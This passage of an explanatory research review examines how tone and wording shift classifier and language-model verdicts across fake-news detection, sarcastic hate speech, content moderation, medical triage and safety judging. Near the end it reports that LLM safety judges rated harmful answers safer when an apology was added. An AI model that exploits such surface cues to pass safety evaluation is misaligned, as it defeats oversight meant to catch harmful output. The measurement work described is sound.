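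If lively wording caused this distrust, a sober rewrite should reduce it. Lai had DeepSeek rewrite 50 real gossip articles in the style of hard news. DeepSeek then labelled five of them as fake, the same number as before. GPT-5.2 labelled 11 of the originals and 16 of the rewrites as fake. Nine of its verdicts changed, seven of them towards "fake", but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time.

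The articles' subject may matter more than their tone. When Lai examined the reasons GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek gave for 85 wrong "fake" verdicts, the most common was that claims about someone's private life can't be verified. A sober rewrite doesn't make such claims easier to verify. The rewrites were also 40% shorter on average, so they may have lost details that made the stories more believable.

DeepSeek's verdicts also varied between runs. Lai reran it on 249 real gossip articles it had labeled fake, using the same prompt and settings, and 94 of the verdicts (38%) changed. Since verdicts change this often without any rewriting, a few changes among 50 rewritten articles are weak evidence either way.

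## Hate speech worded as praise or sarcasm

A fake-news detector at least has the article's claims in front of it. Writers of hate speech often leave the claim unsaid, and readers have to infer it. Here are three invented posts about an invented group:

- Northerners live off everyone else.
- How generous of the northerners to let everyone else pay for them.
- How generous of the northern council to let everyone else pay for its new offices.

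The first two posts make the same claim about a whole people, one as an insult and the other as mock praise. The third sounds almost like the second, but it criticizes a council for a spending decision. A classifier that relies on wording tends to flag only the first post. The right label depends on the claim the writer intends, so it is "hateful" for the first two and "harmless" for the third.

A polite sentence can also be hostile without meaning the opposite of what it says. "I wish them well, but they would be happier somewhere else" is courteous throughout, yet it means that a group should leave.

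Researchers call such posts implicit hate speech, meaning hostility towards a group expressed without slurs, swearing or openly hateful language. Besides sarcasm, it includes stereotypes, coded terms, jokes and metaphors. *Language is Scary when Over-Analyzed* (2024) describes a BERT model that flagged an openly misogynous message but missed an indirect one. To recognize the indirect message as hateful, a reader has to infer the unstated assumption that women are less capable than men.

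### Labelling the intended claim

In *SarcasTraps*, Metin and Keküllüoğlu (2026) tested how well classifiers handle sarcastic hate in Turkish. They collected 479 entries from Ekşi Sözlük, a large discussion site where users write short entries under a shared title. The entries are about Greeks, Jews and Israelis, or immigrants and refugees. Because sarcastic hate is rare, they looked under titles that seemed likely to attract hostility.

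Three native speakers, including Metin and Keküllüoğlu, independently marked each entry as hateful or not and as sarcastic or not. For a sarcastic entry, they first worked out what the writer meant and then judged that claim. Under a title about an "invasion" of a beach by Syrians, one user wrote that the Syrians got tired in the war and asked whether they shouldn't enjoy the beach a little. Taken literally, this is sympathy, but the annotators recognized it as mockery and labelled it hateful. Under another title, which asked whether the Freemasons or the Jews rule the world, someone replied that minibus and taxi drivers do. The annotators labelled that entry sarcastic but not hateful.

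Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as Cohen's kappa does, was 0.755 for hate and 0.659 for sarcasm. The annotators therefore disagreed about a quarter as often as chance would predict on hate, and about a third as often on sarcasm. They then discussed their differences and agreed on all but five entries, which they settled by majority vote. The final test set has four groups:

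| | Hateful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic | 94 | 107 |
| Literal | 154 | 124 |

### Missed hate and false alarms

Metin and Keküllüoğlu tested two BERT-type encoders, BERTurk, which specializes in Turkish, and XLM-RoBERTa, which covers many languages. They fine-tuned each encoder on two existing Turkish hate-speech collections, SU-HS and one by Mayda and colleagues. They repeated every training run with five seeds, which determine the random choices made during training. They also tested GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B as zero-shot classifiers. The table gives recall and precision for the "hateful" label, averaged over the five seeds for the encoders.

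| | Recall, literal | Recall, sarcastic | Precision, literal | Precision, sarcastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTurk, SU-HS | 78.7% | 37.2% | 87.1% | 69.2% |
| BERTurk, Mayda | 81.8% | 40.4% | 83.8% | 60.4% |
| XLM-RoBERTa, SU-HS | 67.5% | 29.4% | 89.8% | 74.6% |
| XLM-RoBERTa, Mayda | 65.5% | 31.7% | 85.4% | 50.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.7% | 81.9% | 82.6% | 56.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.1% | 75.5% | 74.4% | 52.6% |

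The encoders found 66% to 82% of the literal hate but only 29% to 40% of the sarcastic hate. All 20 trained models missed the same 23 of the 94 sarcastic hateful entries, so random variation in training doesn't explain the gap. The entries the encoders missed often contained mock praise, apparent approval or implied threats. The encoders' training data may have included too little sarcasm. *Transfer Learning via Lexical Relatedness* (2025) reports that models detected implicit hate better when they were first trained on sarcasm.

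GPT-4.1 and Llama still caught most of the sarcastic hate, but little more than half of the sarcastic entries they flagged were hateful. Precision depends partly on how common hate is in the sample, so it helps to work out how many harmless entries each model flagged. GPT-4.1 caught 77 of the 94 hateful sarcastic entries. If those 77 were 56.6% of everything it flagged, it flagged 136 entries, of which 59 were harmless. The same calculation for the other models gives these rates:

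| | Harmless literal entries flagged | Harmless sarcastic entries flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Encoders | 9–20% | 9–27% |
| GPT-4.1 | 26% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42% | 60% |

Many of the false alarms were sarcastic political comments. The false alarm rates are close to those in the Chinese test described in the section on reviews, where four models flagged about 60% of harmless texts written in an ironic style.

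The two kinds of model make opposite mistakes, but they are about equally bad at telling hateful sarcasm from harmless sarcasm. GPT-4.1 flagged 82% of the hateful sarcastic entries and 55% of the harmless ones, a gap of 27 points. BERTurk trained on SU-HS flagged 37% and 14%, a gap of 23 points. On the literal entries, the gaps were 73 points for GPT-4.1 and 64 for BERTurk. GPT-4.1's higher recall on sarcasm therefore comes mostly from flagging more sarcastic entries, hateful or not. A website using BERTurk would leave most sarcastic abuse online, while one using GPT-4.1 would remove a lot of jokes and political criticism along with the abuse.

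GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 are well behind today's best models, which may separate the two kinds of sarcasm better.

### Rewrites that keep the claim

The sarcastic and literal entries in this test are different texts, so the comparison doesn't hold the facts fixed as a tone rewrite does. Metin and Keküllüoğlu checked whether the encoders struggled with the new website in general. Two of the four set-ups had a higher F1 score on the literal entries than on texts from their own training collections, and the other two scored four and seven points lower. All four scored about 35 points lower on the sarcastic entries than on the literal ones. The change of website therefore can't explain the drop, but other differences between the entries might, such as vaguer claims or harder subjects in the sarcastic ones.

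Zhao, Patwa and colleagues came closer to a controlled test in *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (2025). They had GPT-4 rewrite 1,000 openly hateful tweets to remove the slurs, insults and open hostility but keep the same target and hateful intent. After people checked the rewrites for meaning, 375 remained. Losing so many suggests that it is hard to remove the hostile wording and keep the claim, even for a language model told to do so.

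Zhao and colleagues then tested detectors trained only on openly hateful examples. Two standard detectors, HateXplain and HateBERT, had macro-F1 scores of 0.55 and 0.56 on the rewrites. The researchers' own detector, CADET, scored highest, at 0.76. They conclude that standard detectors collapse without explicit cues, but they don't report scores on the 375 original tweets, so we can't tell how much of the weakness comes from the rewriting. Sarcasm is also only one of many kinds of implicit wording in the rewrites.

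Zhao and colleagues took a BERT model trained on open hate and tested it on implicit posts from AbuseEval, a Twitter collection. It found all the hateful posts, but its precision was only 14%. About 14% of the test posts were hateful, judging by the make-up of the collection, so BERT must have flagged nearly everything.

The Chinese moderation test, which paired formal and ironic statements, is still the best match for a tone rewrite. Zhou (2026), in *Social Bias in Chinese Large Language Models under Social Media Expressions*, also used pairs, but had six models estimate how many people hold a view, on a scale from 1 (almost nobody) to 5 (almost everyone). In 36 of the pairs, a plainly worded stereotype about a gender, region or occupation became mock praise with the same core claim. The mock praise lowered the average estimate by 0.83 points for GPT-5.5 and 1.56 for Qwen3.7-Max. The smallest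 drop, 0.25 points for MiMo-V2.5, could be chance.

Zhou's July 2026 test shows that fairly recent models still respond to this change of tone, but not that they misunderstood the sarcasm. A model might take "this view" to mean the literal praise or the insult behind it, and the two could well differ in popularity. Informal style may also account for part of the drop. Nearly all the mock praise contained emoji, and in another 36 pairs, rewrites with emoji or slang but no sarcasm lowered the estimates by up to 0.69 points.

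### Commercial moderation services

Many websites send each comment to a company's moderation service instead of training their own classifier. The service returns a score for each category, such as hate or insult, and the website decides what score is high enough to act on.

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five such services with more than five million queries. They used four collections of posts, each half hateful and half harmless. The table compares HateXplain, a collection of short posts with mostly explicit hate, and ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection of implicit hate.

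| | Hate missed, HateXplain | Hate missed, ToxiGen | Harmless posts flagged, HateXplain | Harmless posts flagged, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 20% | 52% | 44% | 7% |
| Google | 4% | 36% | 77% | 39% |
| Microsoft | 10% | 64% | 61% | 16% |
| OpenAI | 9% | 33% | 41% | 6% |
| Perspective | 21% | 75% | 42% | 1% |

Every service missed far more of the implicit hate. On SBIC, a collection of real posts with implicit hate and stereotypes, they missed between 22% and 55%. The services also flagged far more harmless posts in HateXplain than in ToxiGen. Both results would be expected if the services rely on harsh words. "Coward" and "loser" were among the words that caused the most false alarms on HateXplain.

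Part of the problem is the cut-off score above which a service counts a post as hateful. Perspective, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, missed three-quarters of the hate in ToxiGen. Yet given one hateful and one harmless post picked at random, it scores the hateful one higher about 83% of the time. Many hateful posts evidently scored higher than the harmless ones but stayed below the cut-off. A website could catch more of them by lowering the cut-off, but it would also flag more harmless posts.

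To find out why the services missed hateful posts, Hartmann and colleagues used SHAP, a method that calculates how much each word contributed to a score by masking different combinations of words and recording how the score changes. Positive words such as "lucky", "brave" and "respect" often shifted the scores of hateful posts towards "harmless".

Two of the researchers then assigned a cause to each post in a random 5% sample of the misses (1,086 posts). They attributed 4% (Amazon) to 9% (Google) of these misses to positive words, or about 7% overall, although the article's text says roughly 10%. They attributed another 19% to 28% to implicit hate in general. Positive words therefore account for a fairly small share of the misses. The categories are somewhat subjective, since the two coders agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.59). They also judged 7% to 12% of the supposed misses not hateful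 at all.

Hartmann and colleagues ran their queries from March to August 2024 and call their results a snapshot in time. The services may have changed since.

### A newer audit of live chat

Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, tested AutoMod, the chat filter of the live-streaming site Twitch, by sending messages through private channels between December 2024 and January 2025. At its strictest setting, AutoMod blocked 22% of the hateful messages, but only 6% and 7% of the messages in the two collections of implicit hate.

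In one experiment, Shukla and colleagues kept the claim fixed and made the wording harsher. They took 110 hateful messages without slurs that AutoMod had let through and replaced the group's ordinary name with a slur. AutoMod then blocked all 110. Random variation can't explain this change, because when they sent 100 hateful messages twice, the second time mixed with harmless ones, AutoMod blocked the same 35 both times.

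It is reasonable for a filter to react to slurs because they make a message more harmful, but the original messages were already hateful and AutoMod missed every one. Even at a moderate setting, it also blocked 89.5% of harmless statements that used sensitive words to educate or encourage people, although Twitch's rules allow this.

### From single words to written policies

Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) found in *All You Need is "Love"* that adding a single friendly word to a post could lower the score a hate-speech detector gave it without making the post less hateful. Detectors at the time relied largely on words and short phrases.

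Swear words had the opposite effect. When Gröndahl and colleagues added a swear word to "You are great" for emphasis, its Perspective toxicity score rose from 0.03 to 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1.

These exact figures no longer apply. According to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), Jigsaw retrained Perspective several times without publishing a list of changes. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. Perspective closes at the end of 2026, and nobody will be able to repeat the old tests after that.

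Platforms are now turning to language models that apply a written policy. These models can in principle infer what a writer means, and some evidence suggests that they handle implicit hate better than older systems do. Zhao and colleagues tested ShieldGemma 2B, a small moderation model from Google, on IsHate, a collection from several platforms. The model detected 86% of the explicit hate and 74% of the implicit hate, a much smaller gap than in the 2025 audit. Only IsHate gives a usable comparison, because for the other three collections their table repeats the same figures for explicit and implicit hate, apparently by mistake.

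In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested newer systems on hostile words used in a friendly sense, the reverse of mock praise. Members of some groups use slurs for their own group to express pride or solidarity, which linguists call reclaiming a slur. Chance and Chang gave 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs, to four moderation systems, including ShieldGemma and OpenAI's current service, and to four general models, including GPT-4o. Members of the affected communities had labelled the use of the slur in each post as reclaimed or derogatory.

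None of the eight systems reliably agreed with the community members, and those built for moderation had no clear advantage over the general models. When Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt, the models' stated reasons changed more than their verdicts. If the same is true of mock praise, a website won't solve the problem just by adding a paragraph about sarcasm to its policy.

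## Patients whose symptoms are played down

Patients may play down their symptoms because they are embarrassed, hopeful or reluctant to bother a doctor, and friends do it to calm them.

Triage means sorting patients by how soon they need care, so it is a classification task with ordered labels. Advice that is too urgent (overtriage) wastes an appointment or a night in the emergency department, while advice that is not urgent enough (undertriage) can lead to the patient's death.

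### A friend's remark and ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service for health questions from the public, in January 2026. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), OpenAI reported within weeks that about 40 million people were using it daily.

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, began testing ChatGPT Health two days after its launch. They wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that also included findings such as blood tests. ChatGPT Health had to assign each of the resulting 60 vignettes (short case descriptions) one of four levels of urgency: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency department.

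Three physicians set the correct levels. They gave half the vignettes a single level. The other half were edge cases, for which they accepted two neighbouring levels. For example, a suspected blood clot in the leg could justify either an appointment within two days or an immediate trip to the emergency department.

The team submitted each vignette 16 times, once for every combination of four features: the patient's race (Black or white), the patient's gender (man or woman), whether the patient faced an obstacle such as lack of insurance, and whether the patient passed on a remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious". This produced 960 responses, each in a new conversation.

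In the edge cases, the recommendation shifted in 32 of 240 responses with a remark (13.3%) and in 8 of 240 without one (3.3%). Ramaswamy and colleagues report an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). None of the other three features had a significant effect.

Their abstract describes this as a shift, mostly towards less urgent care, that occurred when family or friends minimized symptoms. The details support a weaker claim. The odds ratio combines remarks that gave false reassurance with remarks that raised false alarms, and it counts shifts in both directions. Of the 40 shifts in total, 21 were towards less urgent care and 19 presumably towards more urgent care. Eight of the 40 occurred without a remark, so at most 21 of the 240 responses with a remark became less urgent (just under 9%), and possibly as few as 13. Of the 32 shifts with a remark, 30 stayed within the range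 the physicians had accepted.

The remarks had no clear effect on cases with a single correct triage level. Among those that needed care within 48 hours or immediately, ChatGPT Health undertriaged 15 of 112 cases with a remark and 20 of 112 without one, according to the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. That difference could easily be chance.

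The result that got the most attention has little to do with remarks that play down symptoms. ChatGPT Health undertriaged clear emergencies in 33 of 64 responses, all 64 of which came from two scenarios. An asthma attack accounted for 28 of the errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, accounted for the other five. ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 responses about a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta.

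### Why the risk did not rise twelvefold

Risk is the share of responses that shifted. Odds compare the responses that shifted with those that didn't:

odds = risk / (1 − risk)

The odds of a shift were 8/232 (0.034) without a remark and 32/208 (0.154) with one. The remark made the odds about 4.5 times as high and the risk four times as high. These ratios are close because shifts were rare. They differ more when events are common. For example, if the risk rises from 50% to 90%, it less than doubles, but the odds rise ninefold, from 1 to 9.

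The published figure is much higher than 4.5 because it comes from a model that gives each case its own tendency to shift:

log odds of a shift = constant + b × remark + tendency of the case

"Remark" is 1 if the message includes a remark and 0 otherwise, and the odds ratio is e to the power b. This ratio describes the effect of a remark within a single case, which can be very different from the effect across all cases.

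Suppose that 25 of the 30 edge vignettes never shift, whatever the friend says. The other five are close calls, in which a remark raises the chance of a shift from 20% to 75%. The odds in those five rise twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. But the average chance across all 30 vignettes rises only from 3.3% to 12.5%, which is nearly what happened in the experiment.

These invented numbers show how an odds ratio near 12 can accompany ten extra shifts per hundred responses. The real cases may not divide so neatly. The wide confidence interval reflects the small number of shifts.

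Ramaswamy and colleagues sent each prompt only once, so they couldn't measure a proper noise floor. The 3.3% of responses that shifted without a remark are a rough substitute, though race, sex or obstacles to care may have caused some of those shifts.

### Does the answer format explain the errors?

The prompt told ChatGPT Health to base its answer only on the message and to choose one letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask a question first. *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, 2026) argues that this resembles an exam more than a conversation with a patient.

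They wrote 17 scenarios and gave them to five models. They couldn't test ChatGPT Health because it wasn't available in Australia, where they work. Accuracy was 63.6% in the exam format and 70.1% when the models got ordinary patient messages and answered freely. The format mattered much more in a separate test on asthma. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 responses when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. The count rose from 6 to 25 for Gemini 3 Flash and from 0 to 25 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while two Claude models got all 25 right in both formats.

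This is a good reason not to treat the 52% undertriage rate as a fixed property of the product. It doesn't explain the effect of the remarks, because messages with and without a remark had the same answer format. A forced-choice format might make a remark more likely to change the answer in close cases, but Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test that.

One of their side experiments does bear on the remarks. They ran all 16 variants of the original symptoms-only prompts for the two emergencies on two models, keeping the exam format. The table shows how often each model recommended emergency care.

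| | Without a remark | With a remark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, asthma | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2, ketoacidosis | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, asthma | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, ketoacidosis | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

The asthma difference for Claude could be chance, but a split as uneven as the one for ketoacidosis would happen by chance only about once in 700 tries. Both scenarios are clear emergencies, a category in which remarks had no measurable effect on ChatGPT Health. The reply therefore contains stronger evidence of harm from a reassuring remark than the study it criticizes, though only for one model and one scenario.

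Another side experiment fits badly with the reply's main argument. Fraile Navarro and colleagues removed the exam format from two of the original prompts, both of which included a remark and an obstacle to care. With the format, the five models recommended emergency care in 6 of 10 responses. Without it, they clearly did so in only 4 of 20. The samples are tiny, but the free answers were less urgent than those in exam format. Because both prompts included a remark, the experiment can't show whether remarks have more influence in a free conversation.

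### Hedged and colourful messages

Three studies led by Abinitha Gourabathina at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) changed how the patient writes, rather than adding a friend's opinion to the message. All three used questions from cancer patients and health posts from Reddit. The decisions in each study were whether the patient should manage at home, whether they should come in for a visit, and whether they needed a test or referral.

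A language model rewrote each message in two tones. The "colourful" version adds exclamations and words like "really" and "very". The "uncertain" version adds hedges such as "maybe" and "I think". The uncertain version is closer to understatement, although a patient can be unsure about a symptom without making it sound mild.

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested four models, including GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 3. They also made changes that have little or nothing to do with tone, such as typos. The table gives the shift in recommendations compared with the original messages, in percentage points.

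| Change to the message | Manage at home | Visit | Test or referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Uncertain | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |

Typos show how much the answers shift when the tone stays the same. Uncertain wording shifted the advice on managing at home by under three points more than typos did, and it shifted the advice on visits less. The margins of error for managing at home are around three or four points, so these results give little evidence that hedging has an effect of its own. Colourful wording shifted the advice more, partly towards less care. It raised the share of answers that reduced care by 6.5 points for managing at home and 3.8 for visits, compared with 3.0 and 2.4 for uncertain wording, so an excited patient apparently fared worse than a hesitant one.

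MIT News reports that the changes as a whole affected women more, and that models wrongly advised a higher percentage of women not to seek care.

The study compared the models with clinicians' labels but not with clinicians who had read the rewrites. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, added human readers: 36 medical students, three for each text. They measured stability with mutual information, which expresses how much an answer to the original reveals about the answer to the rewrite:

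mutual information = sum over answer pairs of P(a, b) × log[P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Here, a is the answer to the original, b is the answer to the rewrite, and P is how often an answer or pair of answers occurs. The students had higher values than the models for nearly every question and type of change, so the study concludes that tone influences models more than people.

Mutual information is poorly suited to the comparison because it also depends on how varied the answers are. A student who said "yes" to half the original messages and changed one answer in ten after the rewrite, equally often in each direction, would score about 0.53 bits. A model that produced "yes" for only 2% of messages and never changed an answer would score 0.14 bits, and so wrongly appear less stable. The real models hardly ever recommended managing at home and almost always recommended a test or referral, so their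 low values may partly reflect how little their answers varied.

The rewrites in *The MedPerturb Dataset* also changed more than tone. The uncertain versions of the Reddit posts averaged 264 words, compared with 164 for the originals. One cancer patient wrote that she had almost passed out when she got up, but her husband caught her. In the uncertain version, she also suggests that low blood pressure might be the cause and asks whether to drink some water. In the colourful version, she asks whether to go to the emergency room. A model could reasonably change its answer because of either addition.

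### Ten physicians as a baseline

Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues fixed some of these problems in *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026). GPT-4o rewrote the messages under instructions to add at most one or two hedges or intensifiers per sentence. Ten physicians replaced the students. Three read each text, and no physician saw two versions of the same case. Their majority answer to the original message counted as correct.

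On the original texts, GPT-4o got 91.7% right and the individual physicians averaged 90.5%. GPT-4o scored about ten points lower on colourful texts, and Qwen2.5-32B about 16 points lower. But the original texts included exam-style cases, which have no tone versions because no patient wrote them. According to the paper, these figures aren't matched pairs.

Comparing only Reddit posts removes most of this problem. GPT-4o's score fell from 89.9% to 79.8% on colourful posts and 81.6% on uncertain ones. The physicians' score also fell, from 88.1% to 83.1% and 85.2%. So tone, or something that changed with it, affected the physicians' answers too, but only about half as much as GPT-4o's.

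The paper also includes a properly paired analysis, limited to cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy on whether the patient should come in for a visit. The last column covers rewrites that changed only the patient's sex, in cases where sex shouldn't matter medically.

| | Colourful | Uncertain | Sex changed |
|---|---|---|---|
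| Physicians | +0.9 | +1.0 | −0.1 |
| GPT-4o | −8.1 | −9.4 | −3.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.3 | −3.8 | −2.0 |
| MedGemma 27B | +0.6 | +2.5 | +1.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −15.7 | −19.9 | −13.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | −21.4 | −21.8 | −23.1 |

The physicians' row doesn't vary because the analysis leaves out every case where their majority changed. For the visit question, it left out 26 of 223 colourful texts and 21 of 223 uncertain ones. Changing the patient's sex altered the physicians' majority about as often as uncertain wording did, so much of this change is probably ordinary disagreement between different physicians.

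The last column shows that DeepSeek lost as much accuracy when "he" became "she" as when the tone changed, so its drop is poor evidence that it is sensitive to tone. Most of Qwen's drop also appears without a change of tone. GPT-4o shows the clearest sign of a separate effect of tone, because it lost about three times as much accuracy from either tone as from the change of sex. MedGemma's accuracy hardly changed, but it started at only 72%, so its stability is of limited use to a patient.

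Hedging can lead models to recommend either less care or more. One cancer patient reported a week of difficulty and pain when swallowing and asked whether this was a side effect of treatment. The hedged version changed "difficulty" to "some difficulty" and asked whether it was "likely" a side effect. Four of the five models then stopped recommending both a visit and a test, while the physicians still recommended both. In another case, a patient with stomach pain blamed a spicy lunch. After a similar rewrite, all five models recommended a test that the physicians considered unnecessary in both versions.

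Overall, *Sense and Sensitivity* found that the rewrites made the models more likely to recommend unnecessary care, whereas *The Medium is the Message* found shifts towards less care. The studies used different models and rewrites, so one can't conclude that a hesitant patient will generally get more relaxed advice.

Nobody seems to have repeated these tone tests on the newest models. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers somewhat newer models' answers to questions about breathing problems. In high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 undertriaged in 4 of 50 responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. Understating symptoms could therefore still do harm, but these figures don't measure its effect.

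### Is a friend's opinion evidence?

"My friend said it's nothing serious" changes the tone of a message, but it also adds a claim. Whether a model should respond depends on how much the claim reveals about the patient's condition. Bayes' rule gives the size of the reasonable response:

odds of an emergency after the remark = odds before × (how often friends say this in emergencies / how often they say it otherwise)

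Suppose friends offer such reassurance in 40% of emergencies and 60% of other cases. Hearing it then multiplies the odds of an emergency by two-thirds. If the symptoms alone suggest a 50% chance of an emergency, the chance falls to 40%, but a 99% chance falls only to 98.5%.

On these invented figures, a remark could reasonably change the advice in a borderline case but should hardly ever change it in a clear emergency. ChatGPT Health's results fit this pattern, since the remarks had a clear effect only in the edge cases. Claude Opus 4.6's results on ketoacidosis don't fit it, because the physicians had classed that case as an emergency without hesitation, and a friend's opinion is far too weak a reason for emergency recommendations to drop from eight out of eight to one.

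Even in a borderline case, a fall in the estimated chance of an emergency from 50% to 40% needn't change the advice. If missing an emergency is much worse than an unnecessary trip to hospital, both figures are high enough to justify sending the patient there.

The confidence of the remark can also affect accuracy. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) found that GPT-4o's accuracy dropped when a prompt stated an outside opinion assertively, and recommends hedged wording instead. A confident tone would be useful evidence about the illness from a nurse who had examined the patient, but weak evidence from a friend with no medical training.

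The prompt for ChatGPT Health may have given the remark extra weight. It placed the friend's opinion directly after the patient's age and sex, under "About me", and included an instruction to rely only on the information in the message. It was also unclear from the remark whether the friend had seen the patient or what the opinion was based on. "My friend says I've been talking normally all evening" would be different, because it contains an observation a triage nurse might well ask about.

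## When a changed verdict shows reliance on surface cues

AI companies use language models to rate other models' answers for safety, and these judges respond to tone too. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested eleven judges, all from 2024 or earlier, on pairs of answers to 576 safety-related requests. In one test, they added an apology to the start of an answer and changed nothing else. For example, one answer supplies ten tweets promoting the chemtrail conspiracy theory. The altered version first apologizes that a chatbot cannot respond to the request, then supplies the same tweets.

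GPT-4 Turbo almost always rated an answer with an apology safer than the same answer without one. It may have used the apology as a tie-breaker, since the answers were otherwise identical. In a more realistic test, the judges compared answers from two different models, and Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added the apology to all of one model's answers. This raised that model's share of wins by up to 15 percentage points. One judge, Command R, penalized apologies instead.

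The table puts this case beside the main experiment from each of the earlier ones.

| Case | What changed | What was held fixed | Who checked | Type of model | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, Yi and Huang | Blame became ironic praise | The event described | Four students | Fine-tuned | Recall for complaints fell from 93% to 37% at worst |
| Filings, Cao and colleagues | Companies used fewer listed negative words | Nothing directly; statistical controls only | Nobody | Word list | About one listed word in sixteen disappeared |
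| Earnings sentences, Leippold and Can Turetken | Paraphrases chosen to mislead | Sentiment | GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 30–54% of FinBERT's verdicts flipped |
| News, Tahmasebi and colleagues | Real news became negative, fake news positive | Claims | One expert, 30 articles | Fine-tuned and zero-shot | Macro-F1 fell by 4 to 22 points |
| Hate speech, Metin and Keküllüoğlu | Sarcastic instead of literal entries | Website and target groups, but not the claims | Three annotators | Fine-tuned and zero-shot | Recall was 17 to 42 points lower |
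| Patients, Ramaswamy and colleagues | A friend's remark | Symptoms, word for word | Three physicians set the correct levels | General language model | Shifts in edge cases rose from 3% to 13% |
| Safety ratings, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant | An added apology | The rest of the answer, word for word | People rated only the original pairs | Zero-shot | Share of wins moved by up to 15 points |

We can't rank the cases by the last column, because it mixes different measures and only some researchers searched for the most damaging wording. The columns on what stayed fixed and who checked it matter more here, because they determine how much we can infer about the classifier from a changed verdict.

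### The argument from a flip to a surface cue

A flip is an observation, and reliance on a surface cue is one explanation for it. Getting from one to the other takes four premises:

1. The rewrite states the same facts as the original.
2. The right label is the same for both.
3. The classifier changes its verdicts more than its noise floor would explain.
4. Informed readers don't change theirs.

If all four hold, the verdict depended on wording that doesn't make the label correct.

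The facts are the easiest thing to lose when a rewrite changes the tone, as the altered quotations in the negative news rewrites showed. The company filings were not rewrites, so their facts could have changed along with the wording.

Changing a text's tone can change its correct label even when the facts stay the same. Tonni, Faustini and Dras discuss a requirement called validity in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*: readers must still perceive the relevant meaning of the original in the altered text. If a hateful post no longer seems hateful to anyone after it is altered, a filter that lets it through hasn't been fooled. ChatGPT Health's edge cases raise a different difficulty because each had two acceptable labels. A shift between those two shows that the friend's remark influenced the label, but not that it caused an error.

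The premise about readers still matters once the label is settled, because a label can come from information outside the text, such as a fact-checker's verdict or a physician's judgement of the full case. Readers who get only the text show what a competent person could have inferred from it. For example, hedged and colourful patient messages lowered physicians' accuracy too, so only the part of GPT-4o's drop that exceeds theirs counts against the model. The readers also need to know the setting, since some irony depends on it.

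Even if all four premises hold, they support only a conclusion about wording in general, because a rewrite usually changes length, sentence rhythm and fluency along with tone. Tonni and colleagues give an example from a film review in which the synonym-swapping attack TextFooler changed "graced with the kind of social texture and realism" to "complied with the kind of social textures and lifelike". In an earlier experiment they describe, judges who sorted genuine reviews from TextFooler's versions correctly identified 69.2% of the altered ones, against 50% for guessing. A classifier that changes its verdict on such a text may be reacting to the garbled wording. To attribute the change to tone specifically, researchers need a control rewrite that changes the wording but keeps the tone, or one that adds something irrelevant, such as typos.

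An unchanged verdict is weak evidence by itself that a classifier does not rely on surface cues. Cioboata and Bildea found signs of such reliance in labels that stayed the same after the meaning of the text had reversed.

### Noise floor and McNemar's test

Setting a model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks its next token, to zero does not guarantee the same verdict on identical text, though many researchers assume it does. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant ran their judges twice at that setting. Mixtral 8x7B repeated every verdict, but GPT-4o changed 3.1% of its verdicts and GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7%.

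The same text can get different verdicts on reruns partly because a server processes many users' requests in batches. Depending on the traffic, it may run slightly different code, which rounds the numbers differently. These tiny differences change a verdict only when the scores for two labels are almost equal, and changes in opposite directions tend to cancel. Rerunning GPT-4 Turbo moved the models' overall share of wins by only 0.5 points, so a 15-point shift after an apology is far larger than this random variation.

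To test whether a rewrite did more than noise would, one should compare each text with its own rewrite. Suppose a classifier labels 200 complaints and then a rewrite of each, and the only other possible label is "praise". These counts are invented:

| | Rewrite labelled correctly | Rewrite labelled wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Original labelled correctly | 150 | 24 |
| Original labelled wrongly | 8 | 18 |

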